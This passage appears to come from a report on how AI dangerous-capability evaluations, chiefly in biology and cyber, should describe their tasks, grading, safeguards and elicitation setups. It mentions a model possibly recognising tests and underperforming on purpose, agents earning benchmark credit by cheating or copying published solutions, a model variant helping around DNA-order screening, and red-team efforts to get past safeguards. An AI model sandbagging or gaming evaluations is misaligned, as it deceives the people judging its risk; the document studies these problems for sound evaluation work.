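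Saturation matters most when a developer argues that a new model is no more dangerous than the last one. A flat score supports that argument only if the test could have shown an improvement. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's report, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that biology scores fell slightly on the tests for the company's High level and rose slightly overall on the tests for Critical, the level above it. OpenAI placed the model at High anyway, so the fall changes little. The small rise is more reassuring if the Critical tests left room for a larger one. Mowshowitz also worries that the model may recognise tests and deliberately underperform, which no description of the tasks can rule out.

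### Biology tests in the GPT-6.2 report

OpenAI groups the biology tests in its November 2026 report under three headings: tests for the High level, tests for the Critical level, and "additional informational assessments". The report also describes several newer tests by skill and category, in passages that Turner quotes at length.

Bio-Probe tests whether a model can predict which hypotheses a biology experiment will support. The model reads about the experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the result supports the hypothesis. OpenAI uses the test to explore whether a model could help researchers decide what to test. It is based on 21 unpublished results from seven academics.

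The passage on Bio-Probe omits which areas of biology the results come from and how the academics chose those results. It gives the number of results but not the number of hypotheses, which may differ because one experiment can bear on several hypotheses. The share of hypotheses that turned out to be right also matters, because if it was three quarters, a model could look good by answering "probably" every time. The sample is also smaller than it seems if each academic supplied results from a single project. OpenAI could fill most of these gaps at little risk by giving broad field names and a few counts.

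In EUREKA-Bench, the model must invent and implement new methods for prediction tasks in computational biology. The tasks cover enzyme function, molecular properties, protein stability, gene regulation, and interactions between bacteria and the viruses that infect them. OpenAI measures how accurately each method predicts results that the model has not seen, and grades the method's novelty separately. OpenAI runs the test because scientific creativity could open up dangerous lines of research that are hard to anticipate.

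That description makes clear which skill the tasks test and what category they fall into. It omits how many tasks there are, how they divide among the five areas, and how well existing methods already do on them. The tasks are also only loosely linked to harm. A model could be very inventive at predicting protein stability and still be useless to an attacker, and a reader can't tell how often a model that does well on the tasks could also help one.

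Sequitur Research ran the simulated laboratory test, in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage check of its initial findings. The work would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to design the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no further guidance once a run had started. OpenAI discloses that the simulation represented an advanced and well-resourced facility, so a reader can conclude that the test is more relevant to a well-funded group than to a person working in a garage.

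The passage leaves out how closely the simulation matches real laboratory work, where samples spoil and instruments drift. OpenAI also acknowledges that it has no threshold yet for a worrying score, so readers would be unsure what to conclude even from a very clear result.

OpenAI disclosed less about a pilot exercise on new biological threats, with better reason. Two experts in pandemic science used a version of the model without safeguards and tried to draw out sensitive ideas with short, open-ended prompts. They were imitating an attacker with no specialist knowledge who is looking for something to try. The task was to find dangerous topics, so a list of them would itself be an attention hazard. For that reason, OpenAI withheld the specific findings and published the experts' overall verdict that the model struggles to combine known concepts into creative or novel threats.

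Readers of that passage still learn the type of attacker, the skill, the style of the prompts and the experts' field, but not how original an idea had to be to count as novel. OpenAI could have shown this with an example from a harmless field, such as an idea that would count as novel in bridge design.

### Stand-in tasks

The organisms in the simulated laboratory are stand-ins. A stand-in task is harmless but calls for roughly the same skill as a hazardous one. Evaluators can describe stand-ins much more openly, sometimes down to the full protocol, so outsiders can check the tasks for mistakes or repeat the test. Stand-ins also make physical experiments possible. In OpenAI's *accelerating biological research in the wet lab*, GPT-5 proposed changes to a protocol for cloning (copying pieces of DNA), then used data from new experiments to suggest more. OpenAI chose a harmless experimental system,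 limited the scope of the task, and used the model's behaviour to inform its assessment of biological risk.

The evaluator then has to argue that performance on the stand-in predicts performance on the real task, and that argument depends on which task is harder. Suppose the magicians from the earlier example test their model on tricks from children's magic kits. If it cannot explain those, it probably cannot explain a professional's stage illusions either, so an easier stand-in is useful for showing that an ability is absent. But if it explains every kit trick, the magicians have learned little about whether it can explain stage illusions. If the stand-in is harder than the real task, success is alarming because the model can probably do the real task too, but failure is only weak evidence that it can't. An evaluator should therefore state which task is harder and why, and can often do so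 without describing the real one in detail.

However, a task that is hard for people may not be hard for a model. Models learn largely from text, and scientists have written far more about some dangerous organisms than about many harmless ones. A model could fail at a task involving an obscure harmless organism and do better with a well-known dangerous one. Safeguards can have the opposite effect, since a deployed model may help with the harmless stand-in but refuse the real task.

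One of SecureBio's benchmarks tests whether a model will help someone get around the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. An early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, with some of its safeguards switched off, sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence in the request with a harmless one and then kept helping. SecureBio judged that the substitution reduced the direct risk but that the help could still transfer to harmful inputs.

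Stand-in tasks may be less safe to publish than they look. The closer a stand-in is to the real task, the better it predicts the threat, but the more a worked solution would help an attacker. An evaluator might reasonably publish a close stand-in task but keep the model's successful answer private. A stand-in can also reveal the hazard it represents. A specialist who knows which harmless organism an evaluator used may be able to guess which dangerous one it replaced, which would be a reason to leave the harmless organism unnamed too.

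There is also evidence that test scores can overstate what people will manage in a laboratory. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports on a mid-2025 trial that compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet. The models had a smaller effect than many experts had predicted, and the findings contrasted with benchmark results. Active Site describes the trial as a snapshot for comparison with later ones, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. It better supports the claim that a high score on a written test, whether the tasks are stand-ins or real, does not by itself establish how much a model helps a beginner with laboratory work.

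An evaluator could support the inference from performance on stand-in tasks to dangerous capability by testing ten models on both the stand-ins and a small private set of real tasks, then publishing how closely the two rankings agree. Close agreement would be encouraging but not decisive, because models that are better at most things tend to rank higher on both sets, and the newest model could still be an exception. The method requires someone to write hazardous tasks, which the stand-ins were meant to make unnecessary, but a couple of dozen might be enough, and the evaluator would never need to publish them.

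## Describing the grading

An answer key is enough to grade multiple-choice questions, but open-ended answers and long tasks need a grader. A strict or careless grader can move a score across the threshold the evaluator uses to judge the danger. Evaluators can safely describe most of the grading, because nearly all the hazard is in the reference answers and the detailed marking rules.

### Writing and checking the rubric

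A rubric lists what graders should reward in an answer and how many points each item is worth. *LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, describes how OpenAI and Tacit Labs built a rubric for each of 750 tasks in ordinary biology research. The 173 writers, all with PhDs and industry experience, produced 19,020 criteria, about 25 per task. Every task went through at least two rounds of expert review. Reviewers checked the science and confirmed that the rubric rewarded only what the question asked for and that graders could apply each criterion objectively. If a task had no verifiable answer, at least 90% of the experts had to agree on an answer.

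An evaluator could publish all of those facts about a weapons-related test, but not the rubrics. Liu and colleagues print a sample rubric for a task about choosing cancer treatments. The rubric awards points for naming particular drug targets and for giving percentages within a set range. A rubric like that lists the parts of the correct answer, so anyone who read one for a hazardous task could reconstruct the answer.

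An outline is much safer. An invented example might read: "40 points, of which 10 are for a workable approach, 10 for the order of the steps and 20 for exact quantities." Readers would learn that half the points depend on exact quantities, so a model with good general knowledge could still score badly.

McCaslin and colleagues also ask evaluators to report the rubric writers' qualifications, any independent check, and how they handled ambiguous questions. In their sample text, the evaluator removes five questions on which two independent checkers disagree. This makes the grading more consistent but may also remove some of the most realistic questions, so readers need to know how many were removed.

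Some rubrics are too rigid to credit correct answers. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a rubric that rejects an answer because it uses different units. They also point to Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation RAND, who found their first criteria too rigid and corrected them. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* describes how they used an autograder to mark models' instructions for common laboratory techniques. It lists the sequence of steps among the remaining difficulties in designing rubrics. For example, a rubric that requires one order can fail a protocol that would work just as well in another.

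The pass mark also affects the result. On LifeSciBench, OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind earned an average of 57.6% of the available points but passed only 36.1% of the tasks, because a pass required 70% of a task's points. If a score below 50% ruled out a dangerous capability, the pass rate would rule it out but the average share of points would not. The pass rate is probably the better measure if one missing step would ruin an attacker's work, and the share of points is probably better if the attacker could fill the gaps.

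### Who grades, and how they settle disagreements

A report can safely state the number and qualifications of the human graders, how the evaluator recruited and trained them, how many marked each answer, and whether the grading was blinded, meaning that graders did not know whether a person or a model had written the answer. Without blinding, a grader who expects a model to be wrong may read its answers less generously.

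Graders will sometimes disagree, and how the evaluator handles disagreements affects the score. Suppose three magicians mark 100 of the model's explanations. They agree that 45 are right and 48 are wrong, but cannot agree on the other 7. The model scores 48% if the evaluator drops the disputed answers, 45% if it counts them as wrong and 52% if it counts them as right. McCaslin and colleagues' example text describes a similar case, in which graders discuss their disagreements for 15 minutes and exclude the 7% of responses they still can't settle. One sentence about the procedure is enough for readers to do this calculation themselves.

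Many evaluators use autograders because experts are slow and expensive. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, another RAND study, estimate that their best autograder cost less than a thousandth as much as non-expert human graders. A report that relies on an autograder should name the underlying model and any changes to it, outline its instructions, and give the number of times it marked each answer. Readers need the model's name partly because autograders can favour answers from models in their own family, as McCaslin and colleagues note.

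### Why percentage agreement misleads

To show that their grading is reliable, evaluators often report the percentage of answers on which two graders agreed. This raw percentage can make poor grading look good, especially when nearly all the answers are wrong. In an invented example, two magicians, Ruth and Omar, both mark 100 explanations of easy tricks and 100 explanations of hard ones.

| | Easy tricks | Hard tricks |
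|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 42 | 2 |
| Only Ruth accepts | 8 | 8 |
| Only Omar accepts | 8 | 8 |
| Both reject | 42 | 82 |
| Raw agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.68 | 0.11 |

Cohen's kappa measures how far two graders agree beyond what chance would produce. If p_o is the agreement observed and p_e the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

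A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the hard tricks, Ruth and Omar each accept 10 explanations out of 100, but they both accept only two. They disagree on the 16 that only one of them accepts, so they agree on 84%. If they had each picked 10 at random, they would still have agreed 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of the time, mostly by both rejecting. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11.

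Agreement between graders matters for claims that a model lacks a capability, which usually rest on low scores. Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two graders agree beyond chance, tends to fall when one verdict is rare. A low kappa on a very hard test, where few answers pass, therefore doesn't prove that the graders were careless. Evaluators can avoid this ambiguity by also publishing how many answers both graders passed, both failed, only the first passed, and only the second passed. These four counts contain nothing hazardous.

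Krippendorff's alpha suits designs with more than two graders or partial marks. Spearman's correlation measures how closely two graders agree on the order of the answers, and McCaslin and colleagues accept it as evidence that an autograder matches human experts. But a high correlation alone doesn't rule out a large bias. An autograder that gave every answer half the experts' mark would halve the model's score and still have a correlation of 1.

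### How grading errors change a score

Agreement statistics describe how consistent the grading is, but readers also need to know whether the grader tends to reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. For a test with right and wrong answers, two rates measure this, with careful expert judgment as the standard. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that the grader rejects. An overly rigid rubric lowers sensitivity, and an overly loose one lowers specificity.

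If p is the model's true success rate, the grader accepts some correct answers, p × sensitivity, and some wrong ones, (1 − p) × (1 − specificity). Adding the two gives

observed score = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 600 are correct, so p is 60%. The grader has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 95%. It accepts 450 of the 600 correct answers and 20 of the 400 wrong ones, or 470 in total, so the observed score is 47%. With a rule-out threshold of 50%, the evaluator would conclude that the model lacks the ability, although its true score is ten points above the threshold.

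A reader who knows both rates can run the formula backwards:

p = (observed score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.47 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.70 = 60%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen devised in 1978 for imperfect tests such as medical screening. Readers can't make it without the grader's sensitivity and specificity. If the observed score is 47%, the true score is also 47% with a perfect grader, but only 31% with a lenient grader that has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 75%.

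Lee and colleagues also show that imperfect graders overstate low scores and understate high ones. The errors cancel out when the true success rate p equals (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity). For the strict grader in the example, that is 0.05 / 0.30, or about 17%, so this grader makes any model with a higher true success rate look less capable than it is.

An evaluator can adjust the threshold for the grader's error. With this grader, a true score of 50% would produce an observed score of 40%, so the evaluator would compare the model's 47% with 40%. If the threshold came from people's answers marked by the same grader, it would already include the error, provided the grader marks people's and models' answers alike.

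The correction makes the score less precise, because the evaluator has to estimate the error rates from a sample that experts have also marked. Suppose the test has 200 answers, and the sample contains 100 correct and 100 wrong ones. Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 48% to 73% for the true score. That range doesn't prove that the model is above 50%, but the evaluator can no longer claim to have ruled the ability out.

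When a grader is only slightly better than chance, the denominator of the correction approaches zero and the interval can become too wide to be useful. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found this in real data and compared several alternatives that gave narrower intervals and still covered the true value. Leaving the scores uncorrected was worse, because the 90% intervals for some combinations of grader and model never contained the true value.

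### How reliable autograders are in biology

Dev and colleagues compared autograders with doctoral-level biologists on two unpublished tests. BioTAQ has 48 written answers about biology techniques, each marked by three experts. TwistDNA has logs of AI agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software, each marked by one expert on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers measured the average gap between the autograder's mark and the experts' mark, as a share of the full scale.

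With a simple prompt containing the experts' rubric, GPT-4.1 was off by 12.0% of the scale on BioTAQ and 3.8% on TwistDNA. Three research assistants with little biology training were off by 18.7% on BioTAQ. The autograder's lead over them shrank to a statistically insignificant 1.5 points once the researchers controlled for differences between individual graders. In earlier preliminary work, Persaud and colleagues also found that their autograder matched experts, and they called for a more rigorous study.

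The name of the grading model is a poor guide to its accuracy, which also depends on its instructions. On BioTAQ, Claude 3.5 Haiku was off by 26.3% with the simple prompt, but by 15.5% when it marked one criterion at a time. On TwistDNA, GPT-4.1's error rose from 3.8% to 18.8% when the researchers used software to optimise the prompt. They suspect the software fitted the prompt too closely to artificial practice examples. These models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may well grade better, but the choice of instructions could still matter.

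An average error doesn't show whether the autograders mark too high or too low, so Dev and colleagues chart their bias separately. Their design has a limit common to most validation studies. The experts and the autograders used the same rubric, so if the rubric rejects a correct method, they will agree on the wrong mark. An evaluator can look for such mistakes by asking a few experts to judge a sample of answers without the rubric.

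An evaluator also can't assume that error rates measured on one model's answers will hold for another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI graders mark two small models' answers to general biology questions. Fiedler measured each grader's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. One grader scored 0.53 on one model's answers and 0.18 on the other's. In one comparison, correcting both models' scores with shared error rates made the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence.

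All the BioTAQ answers came from Mistral-7B, a small, fairly weak model. A stronger model's mistakes may be harder to spot, which would lower the grader's specificity. The AAIMES Network, in its *Best Practice* guide to automated evaluation, therefore has good reason to ask for validation against human judgment on a representative sample. For a new model, that sample should include some of that model's answers.

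Readers also need to know how well experts agree with each other, since an autograder can hardly match experts who don't. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking tasks, reports that its autograder agreed with a human grader more consistently than a second human did. A similar check is possible for BioTAQ, which used three experts per answer, but not for TwistDNA, which used only one expert.

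### What counts as success in a long task

A program often grades an agent's work on a multi-step task by checking the final result, and it can credit a success that the agent didn't achieve. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that this check did not reliably indicate success in seven of the ten popular agent benchmarks it examined. Repairs made with the help of the paper's checklist reduced the overstatement of agents' performance by 33 percentage points on one benchmark, CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws in web applications.

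The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the same problem in logs of its past tests. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes how AI reviewers flagged suspicious runs and people then confirmed each case of successful cheating. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, at least 4.8% of all runs earned credit by cheating. The grading program checked only whether a certain effect had occurred on the target computer, and agents had caused it without using the intended flaw. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, agents earned credit in at least 0.3% of all runs by finding published solutions online.

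The 4.8% is a share of all runs, including the failures. If agents had succeeded in 20% of runs, almost a quarter of those successes would have been false.

Whether such a success should count depends on the threat model. If the worry is that an attacker could disrupt a service, an agent that disrupts it by an unintended route is still worrying. If the worry is skill at exploiting software flaws, the run is no evidence of that skill. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding by Cao, Driouich and Thomas that between 27% and 78% of tool-using agents' reported successes had reached the right result while breaking the required procedure. The same caution applies to this finding, because a business would care about the broken procedure but an attacker might not.

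A report should also give the version of the grading program. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), version 2.0 of CVE-Bench fixed validity problems, and a later version changed what counts as success. Yet in February 2026 OpenAI reported a score of 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex on version 1.0, using 34 of the 40 tasks. Readers can't compare that score directly with results on later versions. They also can't subtract 33 points to correct for the difference, because the repairs were tested on different agents.

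Reading the transcripts, the full logs of what agents did, is the most direct way to catch false successes. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes how the institute increasingly supplements success rates with this analysis. Transcripts of cyber tests can contain working attacks, so evaluators should usually keep them private. They can still publish how many transcripts they read, who or what read them, and how many successes they overturned.

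A few sentences can describe much of the grading process. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a harmless example, agents try to improve scientific prediction software. A separate agent calculates each score, using a standard program the tested agent didn't write and data it never saw. Another agent inspects every transcript for cheating, and the researchers checked its verdicts against human judgment.

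### Could developers train to a published rubric?

Evaluators can reasonably object that publishing a detailed rubric shows developers exactly what to train for. Developers want high scores on ordinary benchmarks, but on a dangerous-capability evaluation a low score is more convenient. A developer that knew the rubric could train a model to leave out whatever earns points, which would lower the score even if the model could still help an attacker in other ways. This is a reason to keep detailed rubrics private even when the tasks are harmless.

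The objection also applies to an autograder's exact prompt, because a developer could run the same grader during training and learn what it accepts. The AAIMES Network asks evaluators to publish the prompt, while McCaslin and colleagues allow redactions. Publishing an outline of the instructions seems a reasonable compromise when the full prompt contains the scoring criteria. But withholding the prompt from the public doesn't stop a developer that wrote the test itself, so private tasks held by someone else are a better defence.

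None of this justifies withholding agreement statistics or error rates. A developer that learns that a grader rejects a quarter of correct answers doesn't learn which ones, so it has nothing to train on. Dev and colleagues withheld both biology rubrics as information hazards but still published the error for every combination of model and prompt they tested. The exception is a breakdown that exposes a weakness, such as a finding that the autograder accepts almost any answer longer than a page.

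## Describing the model's setup, tools and scaffolding

In September 2026, one model got two different scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line coding. TechSpot (2026) reported 55.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two share the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards. Some of the five-point gap may be chance, but a reader who saw only one score could easily mistake it for the ability of the underlying model.

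A score means little until the evaluator has decided on the model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools, scaffolding and any extra training for the test. Evaluators can nearly always publish the version and safeguards, and usually the types of tool. Experts disagree about whether to publish the prompts, scaffolding and extra training.

### One model under several sets of safeguards

Developers save many snapshots of a model during training, and these differ in ability. McCaslin and colleagues say a report should state which version the evaluator used for each test, whether it was identical to the released one, and whether the released safeguards were on. If the evaluator tested only a different version, the report should estimate how far its ability differs from the released model's, for example by comparing the two on an ordinary benchmark. These details don't help an attacker, who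 normally can't access an unreleased snapshot.

Anthropic had to use more than one version of the model for its September 2026 report on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The final version refused too often in the expert red-teaming, the human trials and the automated tests on known biological weapons, so Anthropic took several of those scores from an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, which lacked the safeguards that make a model refuse. Anthropic ran its automated tests on novel weapons with the final version.

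The helpful-only snapshot reduced the refusals but may have been worse at science. Anthropic suspects that some failings, such as lacking original ideas and stating guesses too confidently, were more pronounced in that snapshot than in the final model. Anthropic cites those failings as part of its evidence that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace rare experts, so the choice of snapshot may have made the model look safer than it is. Anthropic saw similar failings in the final model and concludes that using the snapshot lowers its confidence only modestly. McCaslin and colleagues point to the same pattern in an older OpenAI report, where the version with safeguards outscored the version without them on two chemical and biological tests. Because switching the safeguards off doesn't guarantee the highest score, evaluators have good reason to test both ways.

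The Anthropic report could label more clearly which snapshot produced each score. In its summary of the risk findings, Anthropic states that all the evaluations in the section used the final snapshot. Two pages later, it explains that several scores came from the earlier one, but doesn't mark which ones. A "version tested" column in each results table would clear this up at no risk.

Anthropic published cyberattack test scores only for Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off. Fable 5.1's safeguards triggered consistently during these tests. When this happens, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces, so Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly as Opus 4.8 does on these tests. If Anthropic had published that score under Fable 5.1's name without explanation, readers would have mistaken the older model's ability for Fable 5.1's.

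A score measured with the safeguards off estimates what someone could do if they had special access or got past the safeguards. To judge how likely someone is to get past them, readers need to know how well they hold, and an evaluator can show this by reporting only the hours spent testing them and the outcomes. Anthropic reports that the testing company Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1, trying to obtain working attacks on publicly documented software flaws. It got no complete attack from Fable 5.1 alone and found no method that worked in all cases. Readers can't tell from this what a team with 1,000 hours would have found.

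### Refusals that look like inability

The magicians' model explained 27 of 60 tricks and refused 24, which gave it 45% when refusals counted as failures. A reader who knows the number of refusals can work out how misleading that might be. Suppose a model gives c correct answers to n items and refuses r of them. If its other answers would stay the same without the safeguards, then

c/n ≤ score without refusals ≤ (c + r)/n.

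The magicians' range is 27/60 to 51/60, or 45% to 85%. Their rule-out threshold of 50% falls inside that range, so they can't rule the ability out. If the model had refused only two items and still explained 27, the range would be 45% to 48%, and they could rule the ability out even if they counted both refusals as successes.

SecureBio's published "refusal-corrected" scores are one estimate within this range. They are accurate only if the model would have done about as well on the refused items as on the rest. Safeguards target the most dangerous items, which may be harder than the others, or easier if specialists have written more about them. Both the corrected score and the refusal count are therefore worth publishing.

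The total number of refusals is one of the safest details to publish. An attacker learns from it that the safeguards work some of the time, which anyone can discover by asking the model a few questions. Refusals broken down by topic are more sensitive because they could show where the safeguards are weak.

Some effects of safeguards don't show up as refusals. When Opus 4.8 steps in for Fable 5.1, the user may get a helpful answer, so the evaluator has to count redirected requests as well. Some developers also use unlearning, a kind of training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, and a model trained this way may give wrong answers instead of refusing. McCaslin and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to recover the knowledge. Unlearning wouldn't be reflected in a count of refusals, so the report should also list the types of safeguard that were active.

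In a long task, an agent may work well for an hour and then refuse a single step. UK AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts from its agent tests and found problems that included refusals and faulty tool use. Reporting only a pass rate would have made both look like failures of ability.

Evaluators should also say how they detected refusals, which takes only a sentence, because the method can change the results. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, used an AI judge to classify models' responses, then checked what results a simpler keyword search would have given. The keyword search would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

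### How much the setup changes a score

Recent estimates of elicitation's effect on a model's performance range from zero to very large. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, UK AISI cites research suggesting that elicitation can improve performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times more computing power would. The techniques it lists include better prompts, outside tools, choosing the best of several answers, and scaffolding.

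UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares scaffolds on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix real problems in open-source programs. The baseline was a ReAct agent, one of the simplest scaffolds, in which the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In late 2024 the best scaffolds built by outside developers raised the success rate by almost 40% over that baseline. For a time, a new model in the simple scaffold could not match the previous generation's best agent. By December 2025 the gap was closing. UK AISI doesn't know whether scaffolding had become less important, or whether the benchmark was running out of hard problems and scaffold developers hadn't caught up with the newest models.

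METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), a smaller experiment, found that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did no better in their developers' specialised coding agents than in METR's default scaffolds. One default is a ReAct agent. The other, Triframe, adds an adviser that considers strategy before every action. The measure was the length of task a model can complete half the time, with length defined as how long the task takes a skilled human.

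Together these results suggest that models depend less on scaffolding for software tasks than they did in 2024. But both results concern software, for which developers have built the most scaffolding. They are weak evidence about biology, where access to a scientific database or a design program could matter more than how the agent organises its work. The two models METR tested date from 2025, so its result may not hold for the newest models.

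Small changes to the setup can still change a score. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on a web browser's code. The model averaged 11.80 of the 16 stages when it worked without interruption, and 12.61 when the software told it to keep trying each time it stopped early. Part of the gain comes from the extra work the model did, and UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* confirms that raising limits on computing power changes measured ability.

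An update to the testing software reversed the order of two models. After Anthropic revised its version of the Virology Capabilities Test so that newer models could use their reasoning settings, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55, while Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful, and it is probably right, but a reader comparing an old report with a new one could draw the wrong conclusion about which model knows more virology.

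In the largest recent study of scaffolding, Gringras ran 60,112 scored tests on six models, each used directly and in three scaffolds. The safety benchmarks covered bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), so the results don't show how scaffolding affects a model's ability to help with a weapon. The study is useful here mainly because Gringras traced how a scaffold altered the test itself.

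On average across models and benchmarks, two of the scaffolds changed the results by less than 2 percentage points, while the third, map-reduce, lowered measured safety by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, gives them to separate copies of the model and combines their answers. This usually removed the multiple-choice options, so the copies answered an open question instead. Gringras also found that the effect varied widely between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

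The same fault could occur in a dangerous-capability evaluation. If the scaffold leaves out an essential part of the task when it prompts the model, the model will look incapable, and readers can't tell why from a report that says only "we used a map-reduce scaffold". The evaluator would have to read the transcripts to notice the omission.

Even a full list of a scaffold's parts may not be enough to predict its effect. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used results from a public leaderboard of agents to make a first estimate of what scaffolds contribute, but found the data too coarse to separate the effects of individual parts. Until someone can measure those effects separately, readers will learn more from scores with and without the scaffold than from a description of its parts.

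### How evaluators search for a good setup

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the AAIMES Network's July 2026 guide, treats elicitation as a series of experiments and recommends dividing the test items into three separate sets. The evaluator explores the model's behaviour on two to five items, adjusts the prompts and settings on a tuning set of about 70% to 80%, and keeps the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. Without this separation, the evaluator may find a prompt that suits the scored questions but would do worse on others.

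The split is hard to apply to small private tests. With a set of 33 questions, such as the one Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4, it would leave only seven to ten for the final score, so one answer would change that score by 10 percentage points or more. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb. Evaluators could instead tune on harmless questions in the same format and save all the hazardous ones for the final test.

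Tuning on the test items usually raises the score, so it weakens a claim that a model has an ability. A low score after such tuning slightly strengthens the claim that the model lacks the ability, because the model failed even with an unfair advantage.

The network also asks evaluators to record every change they make to the setup, including settings they discard, along with the reason for each change and its effect. They should record whether the safeguards were on and why, and any attempts to get past them. The public report can give the hours spent on those attempts and the outcome, but the methods belong in the private record.

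The network's list also includes the company that hosts the model. Hosts can limit how much text a model takes in or compress the model to save money, and either can make it perform worse. The network suggests checking a few early results against published scores and investigating any large discrepancy. Naming the host is harmless and gives readers a possible explanation for a surprisingly low score.

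The network's guide does not cover tests of agents, for which the setup, tools and scaffolding are most difficult to describe. The network says that many of the same practices apply to these tests, but refers evaluators elsewhere for advice on designing scaffolds.

How hard an evaluator should search for a stronger setup depends partly on the threat model. UK AISI notes that attackers differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing budget. A setup that took six engineers two months to build may overstate what a lone beginner could get from a chatbot today. It may still be the right one if the developer plans to release the weights, because anyone could then improve the model and share the result. If a report names the kind of attacker it assumes, readers can check whether the setup fits.

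### The dispute over publishing elicitation methods

McCaslin and colleagues want elicitation described publicly and in detail. For full marks, a report must describe the prompts and how the evaluator designed them, with examples if possible, along with the tools, the scaffolding, the sampling settings and the limits on time and computing power. Their main reason is that outsiders can rarely check whether an evaluator got the best performance out of a model. With enough detail, outsiders can at least compare the setup with good practice and with what a realistic attacker could do.

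The Frontier Model Forum reserves details of a model's setup, tools and scaffolding for trusted networks, though it accepts that they help readers interpret and reproduce a score. It worries that publishing the details could draw malicious actors' attention to dangerous capabilities and help them misuse models. It found too little consensus among experts to recommend publication, but it would let evaluators publish the hours they spent and general principles, such as the use of tools.

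The two positions overlap more than they first appear to. McCaslin and colleagues allow a developer to omit sensitive methods if an outside body vouches for the work, and they accept the name of an open-source framework in place of a description. The remaining dispute is over the ordinary material in between, such as general prompts, settings and privately built scaffolding.

McCaslin and colleagues point out that moderately skilled attackers could already use many elicitation techniques. This weakens the case for secrecy, but a report that singles out the best technique can still be an attention hazard. The hazard is greatest when an evaluator reveals which setup worked best on a dangerous task, and much smaller when it describes a general setup that it would use for any subject.

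If a private scaffold adds nothing to a model's score, as METR found for two coding agents, withholding it protects very little and deprives readers of very little. If it adds 40%, the code would be more useful to an attacker, but readers also lose more when it is withheld. An evaluator can show which case applies, without revealing its scaffold, by publishing one score with a simple public scaffold and one with its own. McCaslin and colleagues include a table of this kind among their invented examples, in which extra scaffolding raises a model's score from 47.3% to 52.6%.

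Anthropic tested how well models could predict which altered shells of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble correctly. It ran the test with no specialised software, with an existing AI model of proteins, and with data from which the tested model could build its own protein model. It published the results for each condition, so readers can see how much performance depended on specialised tools. It also reported the time limit, the hardware and the models' lack of internet access.

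The positions differ most on extra training, or fine-tuning. McCaslin and colleagues require a description of the training data, since a phrase such as "custom fine-tuning" gives readers almost no idea how good the training was. The Forum wants only the few parties responsible for a model's safety to see the specific data that made it better at a biology test. This caution is reasonable for the data itself, which could help someone build a more dangerous model, but less convincing for a summary such as "2,000 expert-graded answers about common laboratory techniques, none of them from the test". That summary gives the size, source and subject of the data, and rules out the simplest form of cheating, which is training on the test.

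Readers also need to know why evaluators trained the model. Training it to stop refusing shows what it can do without its safeguards, while training it to be better at biology shows what an attacker could achieve with the same training. An attacker would usually need downloadable weights or a training service from the developer to do this, so if people can use the model only through a chat window, its score after biology training is closer to a warning about future risk than a measure of present risk.

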